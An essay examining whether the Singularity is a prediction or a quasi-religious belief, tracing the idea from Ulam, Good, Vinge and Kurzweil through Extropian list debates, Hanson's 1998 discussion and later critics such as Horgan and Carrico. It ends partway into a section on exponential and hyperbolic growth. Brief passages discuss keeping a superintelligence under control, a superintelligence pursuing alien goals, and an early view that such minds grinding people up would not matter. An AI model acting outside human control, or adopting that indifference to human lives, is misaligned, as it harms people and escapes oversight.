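# Is the Singularity a Prediction or a Quasi-Religious Belief, and Can Present Choices Shape It?

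## What does the Singularity claim?

The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, breaks with all earlier human history. In the usual account, people first build a machine that matches humans across most intellectual tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), or find a way to raise human intelligence itself. The resulting minds design better minds, which design better ones still, each round faster than the last. This process leads to superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Writers' predictions of what would then happen to people range from an end to disease and ageing to human extinction.

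Supporters present the Singularity as a forecast. Critics have called it a myth of salvation in technical language, closer to Nirvana, the Buddhist release from suffering and rebirth, or to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to take the faithful up to heaven. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people have used the word for several different claims since the 1950s, and an argument against one may not refute the others.

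### The founding statements

The earliest statement is a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) for his friend, a fellow mathematician and pioneer of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise irregular, as 1/x is at zero.

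Ulam's account contains little that could count as a prophecy. He gave no date, did not mention thinking machines or superhuman minds, and did not say whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In a letter of 30 December 1957, Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft of the obituary in haste to meet a deadline. In the published version, Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

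The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defines as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people ever need to make.

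Good made that last point on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many who quote him leave this condition out, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held that March. It gave the word "Singularity" its present sense. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

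Vinge based his confidence mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He had only an analogy for the consequences. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through "what if" questions in their heads. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at far higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He thought von Neumann was still imagining normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches.

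The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) brought the idea to a wide public in *The Singularity Is Near*. Unlike Vinge, who had an event in mind, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a period when technological change is so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045, and said in a Q&A about the book that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept the dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

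Kurzweil's dates come from a calculation that starts with the computing power of a human brain, which he put at about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. By his figures, the price-performance of information technology doubles roughly every year, a thousandfold increase in ten years. A thousand dollars would therefore buy the computing power of one brain by 2020 and of about a thousand brains by 2030. The software would come from scanning and modelling the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasting, traces the year 2045 largely to extrapolated hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale. In 2005 the hardware curve had a century of data behind it, but the guess had no comparable support.

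### Three meanings of the word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had grown tired of hearing people mix these ideas together. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

He called Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the coming decades. Its bolder claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones (growth at a constant percentage rate), so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil says the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years at the pace of the year 2000. Counting each decade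 at the rate it reaches by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

The "event horizon" school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and all technology has come from human brains. The school's core claim is that smarter minds would make a future that differs in kind from the present. Its bolder claim is that nobody can foresee anything at all about that future. Anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play chess as well as it does, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could predict what a superhuman mind will do. Kurzweil also uses the black hole comparison, but he argues that people today can reason about life after the Singularity, just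 as physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

Good's idea, which Yudkowsky shares, is the "intelligence explosion". Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. When an AI system improves the AI systems that come after it, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares the strength of this loop to that of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement sets off, on average, k further improvements of similar size. The total is then 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten and the process dies out. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something external, such as a physical limit, stops it. Yudkowsky's bolder claim is that k is above 1 for minds smarter than any human, and that the process runs at the speed of transistors, which are much faster than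 neurons.

Yudkowsky thinks the three core claims support one another but the bold ones tend to conflict, which raises a doubt about whether the concept is coherent. The question "do you believe in the Singularity?" also has no single answer. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, for example, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) grants that computing has profited from exponential trends, such as the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1975. He also expects AI to exceed human intelligence, and in 2016 he put that 30 or 40 years away, not far from Kurzweil's 2045. But he rejects the intelligence explosion. He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability to do it, and that returns may diminish. If each generation of a machine gains only half as much as the one before, the machine could improve itself forever without getting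 beyond double its original intelligence, because a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. Walsh is still a sceptic about the Singularity because he disagrees with Good and Yudkowsky about how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

### Machines or enhanced humans

Accounts of the Singularity also differ on who becomes superintelligent. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) found that careful accounts share the elements of acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity, a break after which the old measures and expectations fail. But in some accounts software minds overtake humanity, while in others people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves. The second outcome is a hope of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology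 to overcome human biological limits. Eden observes that writers usually present the machine version as a threat to human existence and the human version as an escape from disease, ageing and hunger. People who disagree about whether to fear or welcome the Singularity may therefore be thinking of different events.

In 1993, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might "wake up"; a large network might do so together with its users; a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. His suggestions for getting started were simple, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments.

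Kurzweil's account combines human enhancement with machine intelligence. Eden classifies it as human enhancement, and Kurzweil does foresee tiny robots in the bloodstream that link the brain to machines. But in his sequence, machines match human intelligence first and then redesign themselves, and from the 2030s the nonbiological part of human thought outweighs the biological part. It is hard to say whether the resulting beings would be enhanced people or machines with human ancestors, and the difference matters to people who hope to become such beings.

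### The two claims of a singularitarian

A singularitarian is someone who expects a Singularity and thinks people should act to make it go well. The word dates from 1991 and at first meant only someone who believed in the concept. Yudkowsky gave it the activist sense in a statement of principles in 2000, and Kurzweil titled a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian".

The position combines two claims: that a Singularity is likely soon, and that people should act now to shape it. Someone can accept one without the other. A fatalist might expect the Singularity within twenty years and see nothing useful to do about it. Walsh doubts that it will happen, yet he urges people to start planning now for AI's effects on work and war. The case for acting requires less certainty than the prediction does, just as people build flood walls against floods that will probably not come next year.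 But it also assumes that human action can alter the result.

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because competition between countries and companies would defeat any ban. But he also thought people could influence how it happens, writing that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared the situation to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and admitted that the right push may be hard to identify.

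### Forecast, myth and religion

A forecast, as used here, is a claim about the future that events can show to be wrong. It must state what will happen and give either a date or a probability. Vinge's paper meets this standard better than its reputation might suggest, because he described what people would observe if no Singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, since engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design.

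A myth, as used here, is a story that gives meaning, whether or not it is true. People use it to understand their place in the world and what they may hope for or fear. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the minute, and a village can interpret the same eclipse as a judgment on its king. The village's interpretation doesn't affect whether the prediction is correct.

The same claim can therefore be both a forecast and a myth, and the founding texts of the Singularity mix the two. Good's paper is mostly a technical theory of how assemblies of brain cells might produce thought, but his summary ends with the guess that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image", which reverses the Genesis account of God creating man. Kurzweil presents over forty graphs, but he also divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the last of which he calls "The Universe Wakes Up". The Los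 Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* quotes his opening lines, which say the coming Singularity will transform every part of life "from sexuality to spirituality". No graph could settle whether the universe was meant to wake up, though data on the price of computing can count for or against the year 2045.

Religion, the broadest of the three terms, here means a shared body of belief and practice that ties its members to something they hold sacred or ultimate, and that usually tells them how to live and what to hope for in the face of death. A belief is quasi-religious if it has some of these features but lacks others. An example is the hope of beating death through technology, without any worship. In his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky mockingly listed "geek religion" as a fourth meaning of the Singularity, invented by people who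 read about it third-hand and miss all three of the real theses. His irritation is understandable, but it doesn't refute the comparison, because a person can understand all three theses and still hold them as others hold a faith.

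## How have futurists argued about what kind of claim it is?

### The Extropians and "Singularity-worship"

Transhumanists who shared most of the hopes for the Singularity were among the first to complain that it was turning into a religion. They belonged to the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, many of them libertarians. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the movement's magazine began in 1988 with fifty copies, edited by the philosopher Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991.

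Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was posting to the list by November 1996. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he later recalled coming to the idea when he read, in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*, a sentence about human history arriving at a place "where extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Religious converts tell stories like this, though so do people who have found their profession.

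In *Sites*, a message sent to the list a few months after that library visit, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity". The essay contained an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky (1996) set out the reasoning in a post that December. He argued that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue, to blow their nose, to stop an itch. The meaning of life would have to be a goal that justifies itself. Yudkowsky could not work out what that goal was, but he thought that minds far beyond the human level, which he called Powers, might, so creating them was the best goal in the meantime. He also expected the Powers to be ethical, because a mind that questions all its goals would look for the self-justifying one and act on it. He wrote that if human lives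 turned out to have no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

The argument assumes that morality consists of facts that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, and that discovering them would be enough to make the mind obey them. Yudkowsky partly acknowledged that the second assumption might be false, since he made the conclusion depend on whether the discovered meaning could override the goals already built into the Power.

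Other Extropians were more skeptical. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quoted with approval the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who wrote that there had been far too much "singularity-worship" on the list and that many members saw the event as inevitable, easy and "Destiny itself". Sandberg considered it a neat idea of Vinge's that fitted some trends. He saw no more support for its inevitability than for that of the dictatorship of the proletariat, the workers' rule Marx predicted, and he asked for a well-researched paper if anyone had one. A member writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) had suggested the day before that "Singularity" might be a poetic term, no more rigorously accurate than "sunrise". The same post quotes Yudkowsky, who wanted to avoid the word "Extropian" when presenting the idea to outsiders because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult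 phenomenon".

One critic in the thread charged that the concept could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky (1996) replied that he could see why his view looked like religious ecstasy, but that it came from experience rather than the tradition of the Apocalypse. He knew what it was like to read an author whose mind he could not match, and he had recently fixed in fifteen minutes a program he had failed to fix for days while on Prozac. If a modest change in one person's ability made that much difference, he argued, a mind hundreds of times better would solve today's problems in seconds. His experience is evidence that ability matters a great deal for some tasks, but it is weak evidence about minds hundreds of times better because it covers a tiny part of that range.

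Yudkowsky couldn't see how believing "we should make transhumans ASAP" could make anyone passive. Sandberg (1996) could, guessing that 95 per cent of people, on hearing that individuals might change the entire future, would be frightened by the responsibility and leave it to somebody else. Later that month another member, Hara Ra (1996), remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

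Yudkowsky conceded the point about passivity the following August. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, he described a professor who had read his essay, liked it, and said he might retire because everything he did would soon be obsolete. The professor was working on more efficient chickens, which Yudkowsky thought were useful right now. "It looks like Sandberg was right", he wrote, in a passage quoted in a reply by Russell (1997), another list member. Russell argued that people who welcome the Singularity, unlike those who worship it, know that it takes people to make it happen, and that it would not happen if everyone sat back to worship. Yudkowsky's concession rests on one remark, which the professor may have meant as a joke. It concerns how the idea affects believers, and Yudkowsky had not changed his mind about whether the Singularity was coming.

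The most famous insult in the dispute compares the Singularity to the Rapture. The joke goes back at least to December 1996, when Forste's post in the same thread referred to "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Two years later Yudkowsky used "Techno-Rapture" without embarrassment as another name for the final stage of the process. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan credited the phrase "the rapture for nerds" to the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. The now standard form, "rapture of the nerds", is the title of a novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross.

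### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's concept

The economist Robin Hanson organized the first sustained examination of the idea by people sympathetic to it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they never stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment only on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The Extropians' e-mail list then held two weeks of open discussion in September 1998.

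Several commentators raised the comparison with religion themselves. The science-fiction writer David Brin placed the Singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill. He wrote that Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists and enthusiasts for nuclear power and space colonies had each placed this hope in one branch of science, often with contempt for contemporary society and a belief in salvation outside it. Brin still said he believed in a coming Singularity, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading and that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity from them. That is a reason to want a Singularity, and perhaps to work for one, but not to expect one, and it is a good example of the thinking he had just described.

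The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the Singularity "the Spike", regretted that its expected date fell so close to those in prophecies of the End Time and the Rapture. He asked whether the hope was any better than a "cargo-cult delusion". He answered that science, which is fallible but tests its claims, promises to deliver in this world what religions had promised in another. He thought the subject needed "not reverence but hard thinking and public dialogue", and that if people refused to think about the Spike because it seemed frightening or silly, they would lose the chance to steer it.

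More, who founded the movement's magazine, thought the Singularity appealed to people because it combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He took that as a reason to check the idea carefully. He disputed two of its assumptions and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. A faster machine with human-level intelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

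In his own comment, Hanson argued against the feedback loop in which an engineer repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter. Designers usually make the easiest improvements first, he argued, but people who imagine this loop assume that each further 1 per cent is as hard to find as the last. Schools likewise teach the most valuable concepts early, and the gains from further schooling shrink. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up the growth in transistor numbers, because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better. Hanson granted that growth may speed up as the world economy gets larger, but this would have been happening for thousands of years and would give no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

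Alexander Chislenko, an Extropian theorist, said that over the years he had stopped expecting a single point at which development would break. He had noticed that forecasters pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. They plotted population until its growth slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. They moved on to expansion into space, then turned to computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for the current curve. He wrote that a trend projected without understanding its mechanism is not a law, and recalled working out with his son, who was growing fast, when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe. He also argued that more computing power would not be enough, because if programmers in 1998 could model a small insect, a million times the speed and memory would only let them model many insects very fast.

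Vinge responded that computing differs from the earlier curves because it is plausibly connected to creating superhuman minds. That is a fair answer to Chislenko's history, but it doesn't address the argument about fast insects.

The commentators directed most of their criticism at Vinge's claim that humans cannot know what lies beyond the Singularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge seemed to combine: Verticality, an almost vertical rise in the speed of progress; Superintelligence; and Unpredictability. Any of them could be true without the others. Bostrom argued that if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, since they could not tell what effect their actions would have. He thought they could know quite a lot, because a superintelligence would reshape the world to fit its values,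 and its makers could influence those values. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen made a related argument from physics and computer science, that people can learn the limits of a technology long before anyone builds it. In 1982 two groups used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. That limit will apply to a superintelligence too. Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would dominate people. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things.

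Sandberg's comment was about who would reach the Singularity first. A technology that helps its users acquire the next one early could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else. He argued that trade, scientific publication and the speed at which new products now spread work against this, and that a small group lacks the specialists to lead in every field. The United States could not stop others from building nuclear weapons, even though these had seemed certain to give their first owner unlimited power. In an earlier remark that both Broderick and Hanson quoted, Sandberg had called the version of the Singularity in which people become something unknowable the most dangerous of all. He said that believers end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, just as Christians say "It is the Will of God".

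Yudkowsky made the strongest statement of faith, writing that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He claimed that every intelligent species that survives long enough goes through a Singularity, and that the result will be better than people at working out what is good. He gave no evidence about other species, and none was available.

### What Vinge conceded

Vinge was receptive to the psychological criticism. He told Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and that any thinker who denies such a bias is self-deceiving. He told Yudkowsky that he felt like shouting "Yes, yes!" He then pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true. He added that such a claim is sometimes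 true, and that the only remedy is to watch events.

He also became less sure that superhuman minds would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured the strong version of that claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. A superhuman mind might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, and its conscious part might not be much deeper than a human's.

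On the e-mail list, Hanson pressed Vinge about dates and speed. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, he granted that most thoughtful people would accept the modest claim that descendants who survive for another billion years may build superhuman AI and a world nobody can now picture. But Vinge seemed to him to be claiming that superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades and transform itself within a few years after that, which few people endorsed.

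In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge answered by reducing his point to two statements. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the second was that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said everything else was speculation that he enjoyed. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and gave up. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept in mind, but it seemed to mean only "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson said that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but would not defend them.

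This exchange bears on whether the Singularity is a prediction, because Vinge's two statements are much easier to defend than his 1993 paper but much harder for events to refute. Even so, Hanson's verdict is a little harsh. In the same post, Vinge ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them. He put a very fast takeoff first and no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. His written replies also named signs that the Singularity was on its way. Programmers would stop using strictly deterministic methods for their largest systems, there would be lasting technological unemployment, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms.

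Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, tested the claim of unknowability with the common analogy that humans will be to posthumans as insects are to humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, and so correctly "predicts" the few things about people that concern it. Humans might predict a superintelligence to about that extent. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, thought that if superintelligence means making things no single mind can grasp, companies had already achieved it and the Singularity had already happened.

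Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept to stop the Singularity from becoming "all things to all people". Yudkowsky objected in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Vinge had only noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that his own question was about "*Earth's* Singularity". If the Singularity is real, he has a point, because astronomers settle questions about a comet by observing it, not by interviewing the person who first saw it. However, nobody can observe the Singularity in this way.

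Yudkowsky was not among the eight listed authors when *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the discussion (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). By then he no longer held the views he had defended in the discussion.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

In 1998, Yudkowsky warned programmers never to try to control an AI except with truthful logic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, when Yudkowsky still wanted to bring about the Singularity sooner. Within eight months he began to worry that high intelligence would not automatically make a mind benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated it as an open question whether a machine mind would be helpful or hostile, and looked for designs that would make it benevolent.

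Yudkowsky had given up the premise his 1996 argument depended on. If a mind can be very intelligent and still want park benches, the Powers may not discover the meaning of life on everyone's behalf and act on it, and the interim goal of reaching the Singularity as fast as possible becomes reckless. This change of position did more than any other in this history to reduce the resemblance to religion, because it removed the guarantee that a higher being would be good. Yudkowsky still expected a single event to decide the fate of humanity, but he now thought some of its possible outcomes were terrible.

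Yudkowsky has always denied that the belief is religious. When Horgan asked him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* whether he was religious in any way, he said no. He told Horgan that a person who has made a mistake should say "Oops" and admit they were not even a little right, and that humanity should do the same about religion.

### The popular phase

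Kurzweil's 2005 book brought the dispute to people who had never read the Extropians. *The Futurist* magazine ran an article called "The Singularity and Human Destiny" in 2006, and the Singularity Summit conferences brought believers together with some doubters. The futurist Jamais Cascio spoke there in 2007. A year later the organisers invited Horgan to San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls being "the token skeptic". Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies, and Horgan answered with areas where science was not advancing, such as cancer, schizophrenia and how brains produce minds. He also got a laugh by telling the audience that he had once become a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip and had not enjoyed it.

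Horgan's examples are evidence against the claim that all technology accelerates together, but they are weak evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, which requires rapid progress only in the design of intelligent machines.

In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the Singularity. In it, Gordon Moore, whose observation about transistors supplied Kurzweil's best-known curve, said he did not expect the Singularity ever to happen. Horgan, in his contribution, called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the yearning for transcendence understandable in a world with so many problems, but he wanted scientists and engineers to solve those problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". Kurzweil answers such criticism by saying that his predictions come from data, and that his critics imagine progress as a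 straight line when the record is exponential.

The rhetorician Dale Carrico made the religious charge more systematic. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he distinguished mainstream futurology from what he called "superlative" futurism. He regarded mainstream futurology, the trend-spotting of think-tank papers, corporate presentations and TED talks, as a form of marketing. Superlative futurists, he argued, inflate the exaggerations of that marketing into articles of faith.

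According to Carrico, the believers redirect ordinary public questions towards the traditional attributes of God. Concerns about network security and usable software become hopes for superintelligence, which corresponds to omniscience. Medical research and access to healthcare become hopes for "supercapacitation", meaning enhanced bodies and very long lives, which corresponds to omnipotence. Arguments over welfare become hopes for a technological superabundance that would make politics unnecessary, which corresponds to God's perfect goodness. Carrico added that the believers have membership organisations and gurus whom few people outside their circle take seriously.

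Carrico's distinction helps explain how the same conference can promote both next year's gadgets and eternal life. He believed that the two kinds of futurism were continuous, and that the extreme kind made the faults of the ordinary kind easier to see. The translation into divine attributes is less convincing, because any proposal for a more capable machine can be described as a step towards omniscience, including one that works. Carrico also argued that it makes no sense to say technology in general is accelerating, because there are only particular technologies, some speeding up while others stall. That is a serious objection to Kurzweil but not to Good, whose argument was about one particular kind of machine.

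### The academic phase

While Horgan and Carrico were treating the Singularity as a belief to be explained, Eden was trying to turn it into hypotheses that scholars could test. By 2009, Eden reports, his group had collected many valid criticisms but could not tell which arguments they were aimed at. The group organised a conference track at a European meeting on computing and philosophy in Barcelona that July, and another track in Munich in October 2010. Speakers applied risk assessment methods and compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. No participant argued that people should ignore the risks of AI, but those who thought the subject worthless had little reason to attend.

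Twelve years after Hanson tried to hold a debate on the merits, the organisers concluded that a proper one had still not taken place. In 2010 they asked experts with opposing views to write essays that addressed each other. The volume, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), included a short rebuttal by a known critic after each essay. Its fourth part contained essays by sceptics, some of whom, such as Diane Proudfoot and Selmer Bringsjord with his co-authors, treated the Singularity as a religious idea. Other scholars also took up this comparison, including the transhumanist sociologist Hughes (2012), who wrote about millennialism in a journal of religion and science.

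Eden found the physicist Eric Chaisson the most powerful critic, and Chaisson's criticism did not mention religion. Chaisson measures a thing's complexity by how much energy flows through each gram of it per second, and finds that this quantity rises from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. He accepts that change is accelerating and expects superintelligence. He rejects only the idea of a break, because he sees no reason why the next step should matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier ones. He therefore agrees with believers about nearly everything a forecaster could observe, but doesn't think it deserves to be called a Singularity.

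By 2016 Eden was more worried about ridicule than about bad arguments. News outlets were reporting that celebrated scientists feared the end of the world, and opponents were dismissing those fears as cultish "Rapture of the Nerds" nonsense. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden wrote that scientific controversies often make headlines, but that critics in this one denied there was anything legitimate to discuss. He blamed films such as *The Terminator* for much of the confusion. Critics would refute a robot uprising that no careful author had predicted, and readers would conclude that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered. Eden feared that this would leave governments without a policy.

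Eden was right that sounding like the Rapture does not make an idea false. But he was not neutral, because his think tank existed to study the subject. Its board included Sandberg, who had once hated the "silly meme". The ridicule in this case also began as an honest complaint. Forste was a member of the list when he joked about the Rapture, and he was objecting to how his fellow members talked.

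### New words, and the return of the old one

Many of the people who took the idea seriously had meanwhile stopped calling it the Singularity. On his website, Yudkowsky says that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when his institute was founded and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He adds that the kind he works on has little to do with Moore's law, "so forget the word". His institute dropped the word from its name. Bostrom called his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and researchers and companies increasingly used that term or "AGI". Governments have since adopted both terms.

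The new words describe only what a machine can do. They leave open whether there will be a break in history, whether anyone can see past it, and whether the result will be good. Bostrom had asked for this kind of separation in 1998. But changing the vocabulary doesn't change what people hope for. Horgan describes a video clip in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answers a question about climate change by saying it will not be particularly hard to address once there is "a really powerful superintelligence".

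The old word never quite disappeared, and some technologists returned to it with its religious associations intact. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, published three decades after Vinge's paper, describes a dispute over AI between "warring cults" that both built on his work. It cites a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen says "we believe" 113 times and honours "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The first is the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. The movement calls itself a "meta-religion" and trusts in a "technocapital Singularity". That self-description is better evidence of quasi-religious belief, even if the members are partly joking, than the count of "we believe", which proves little because political manifestos are full of such phrases.

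In June 2025 Altman published an essay titled "The Gentle Singularity". Vinge had used the word "gentle" in 1998 for the slow takeoff he expected if people and their technology grew together into a kind of superorganism. A gentle Singularity also sounds much like More's Surge, which More offered as an alternative to a Singularity.

In October 2025 Horgan wrote that he used to find the Singularity cult funny but that it now scared him, because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT had surprised him, and he accepted that systems like it were already transforming the culture. Some of the richest men in the world now believed in some version of the Singularity, and they had grown close to Trump, who was cutting regulation of AI and encouraging investment in it. Horgan wrote that it was "no longer enough to smirk". He still stood by his 2008 description of the Singularity as a pseudoscientific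 fantasy, on the grounds that science had made no breakthrough against cancer or mental illness and had not explained the mind. As in his debate with Kurzweil, he relied mostly on facts about medicine, which are little help in predicting how far machines will advance.

Horgan recommended Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) for the scrutiny he now wanted. According to Horgan, Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, asks whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonisation are feasible, whether they are desirable, and what their promoters want. He especially criticises longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the welfare of the trillions of people who may live in the future. Horgan thinks this view lets billionaires present their ambitions as altruism. Becker also helped Horgan see the cult as a mutant form of capitalism,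 whose leaders want more life and territory as well as more money. In one of Becker's video clips, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, calls stasis the greatest problem facing humanity and proposes moving into space so that population and energy use can keep growing.

An argument about motives cannot show that a forecast is wrong, so Becker's case against the forecast has to rest on what he says about feasibility. Horgan's own complaint has shifted from whether the claim is true to how much power the people making it have. He does not object to speculation about the far future, and he admires the physicists Freeman Dyson and David Deutsch for it. In his view, Dyson and Deutsch only invite readers to imagine something, while the billionaires expect the public to take their visions seriously and help pay for them through taxes.

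## Is the concept clear enough to be a prediction?

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A forecast has to state what will happen, and the word "Singularity" suggests something specific. In mathematics, it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Whether a quantity ever becomes infinite depends on how it grows.

Money in a savings account grows exponentially. The equation is dx/dt = kx, where the amount added per unit of time is a fixed fraction k of the amount already there. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, x reaches about 2.7 in year 10 and about 22,000 in year 100. x is finite at every date.

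In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The simplest equation is dx/dt = kx², under which a quantity ten times larger grows at ten times the percentage rate. Its solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date when the denominator reaches zero. With the same starting values, T is year 10.

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
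| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | no value |

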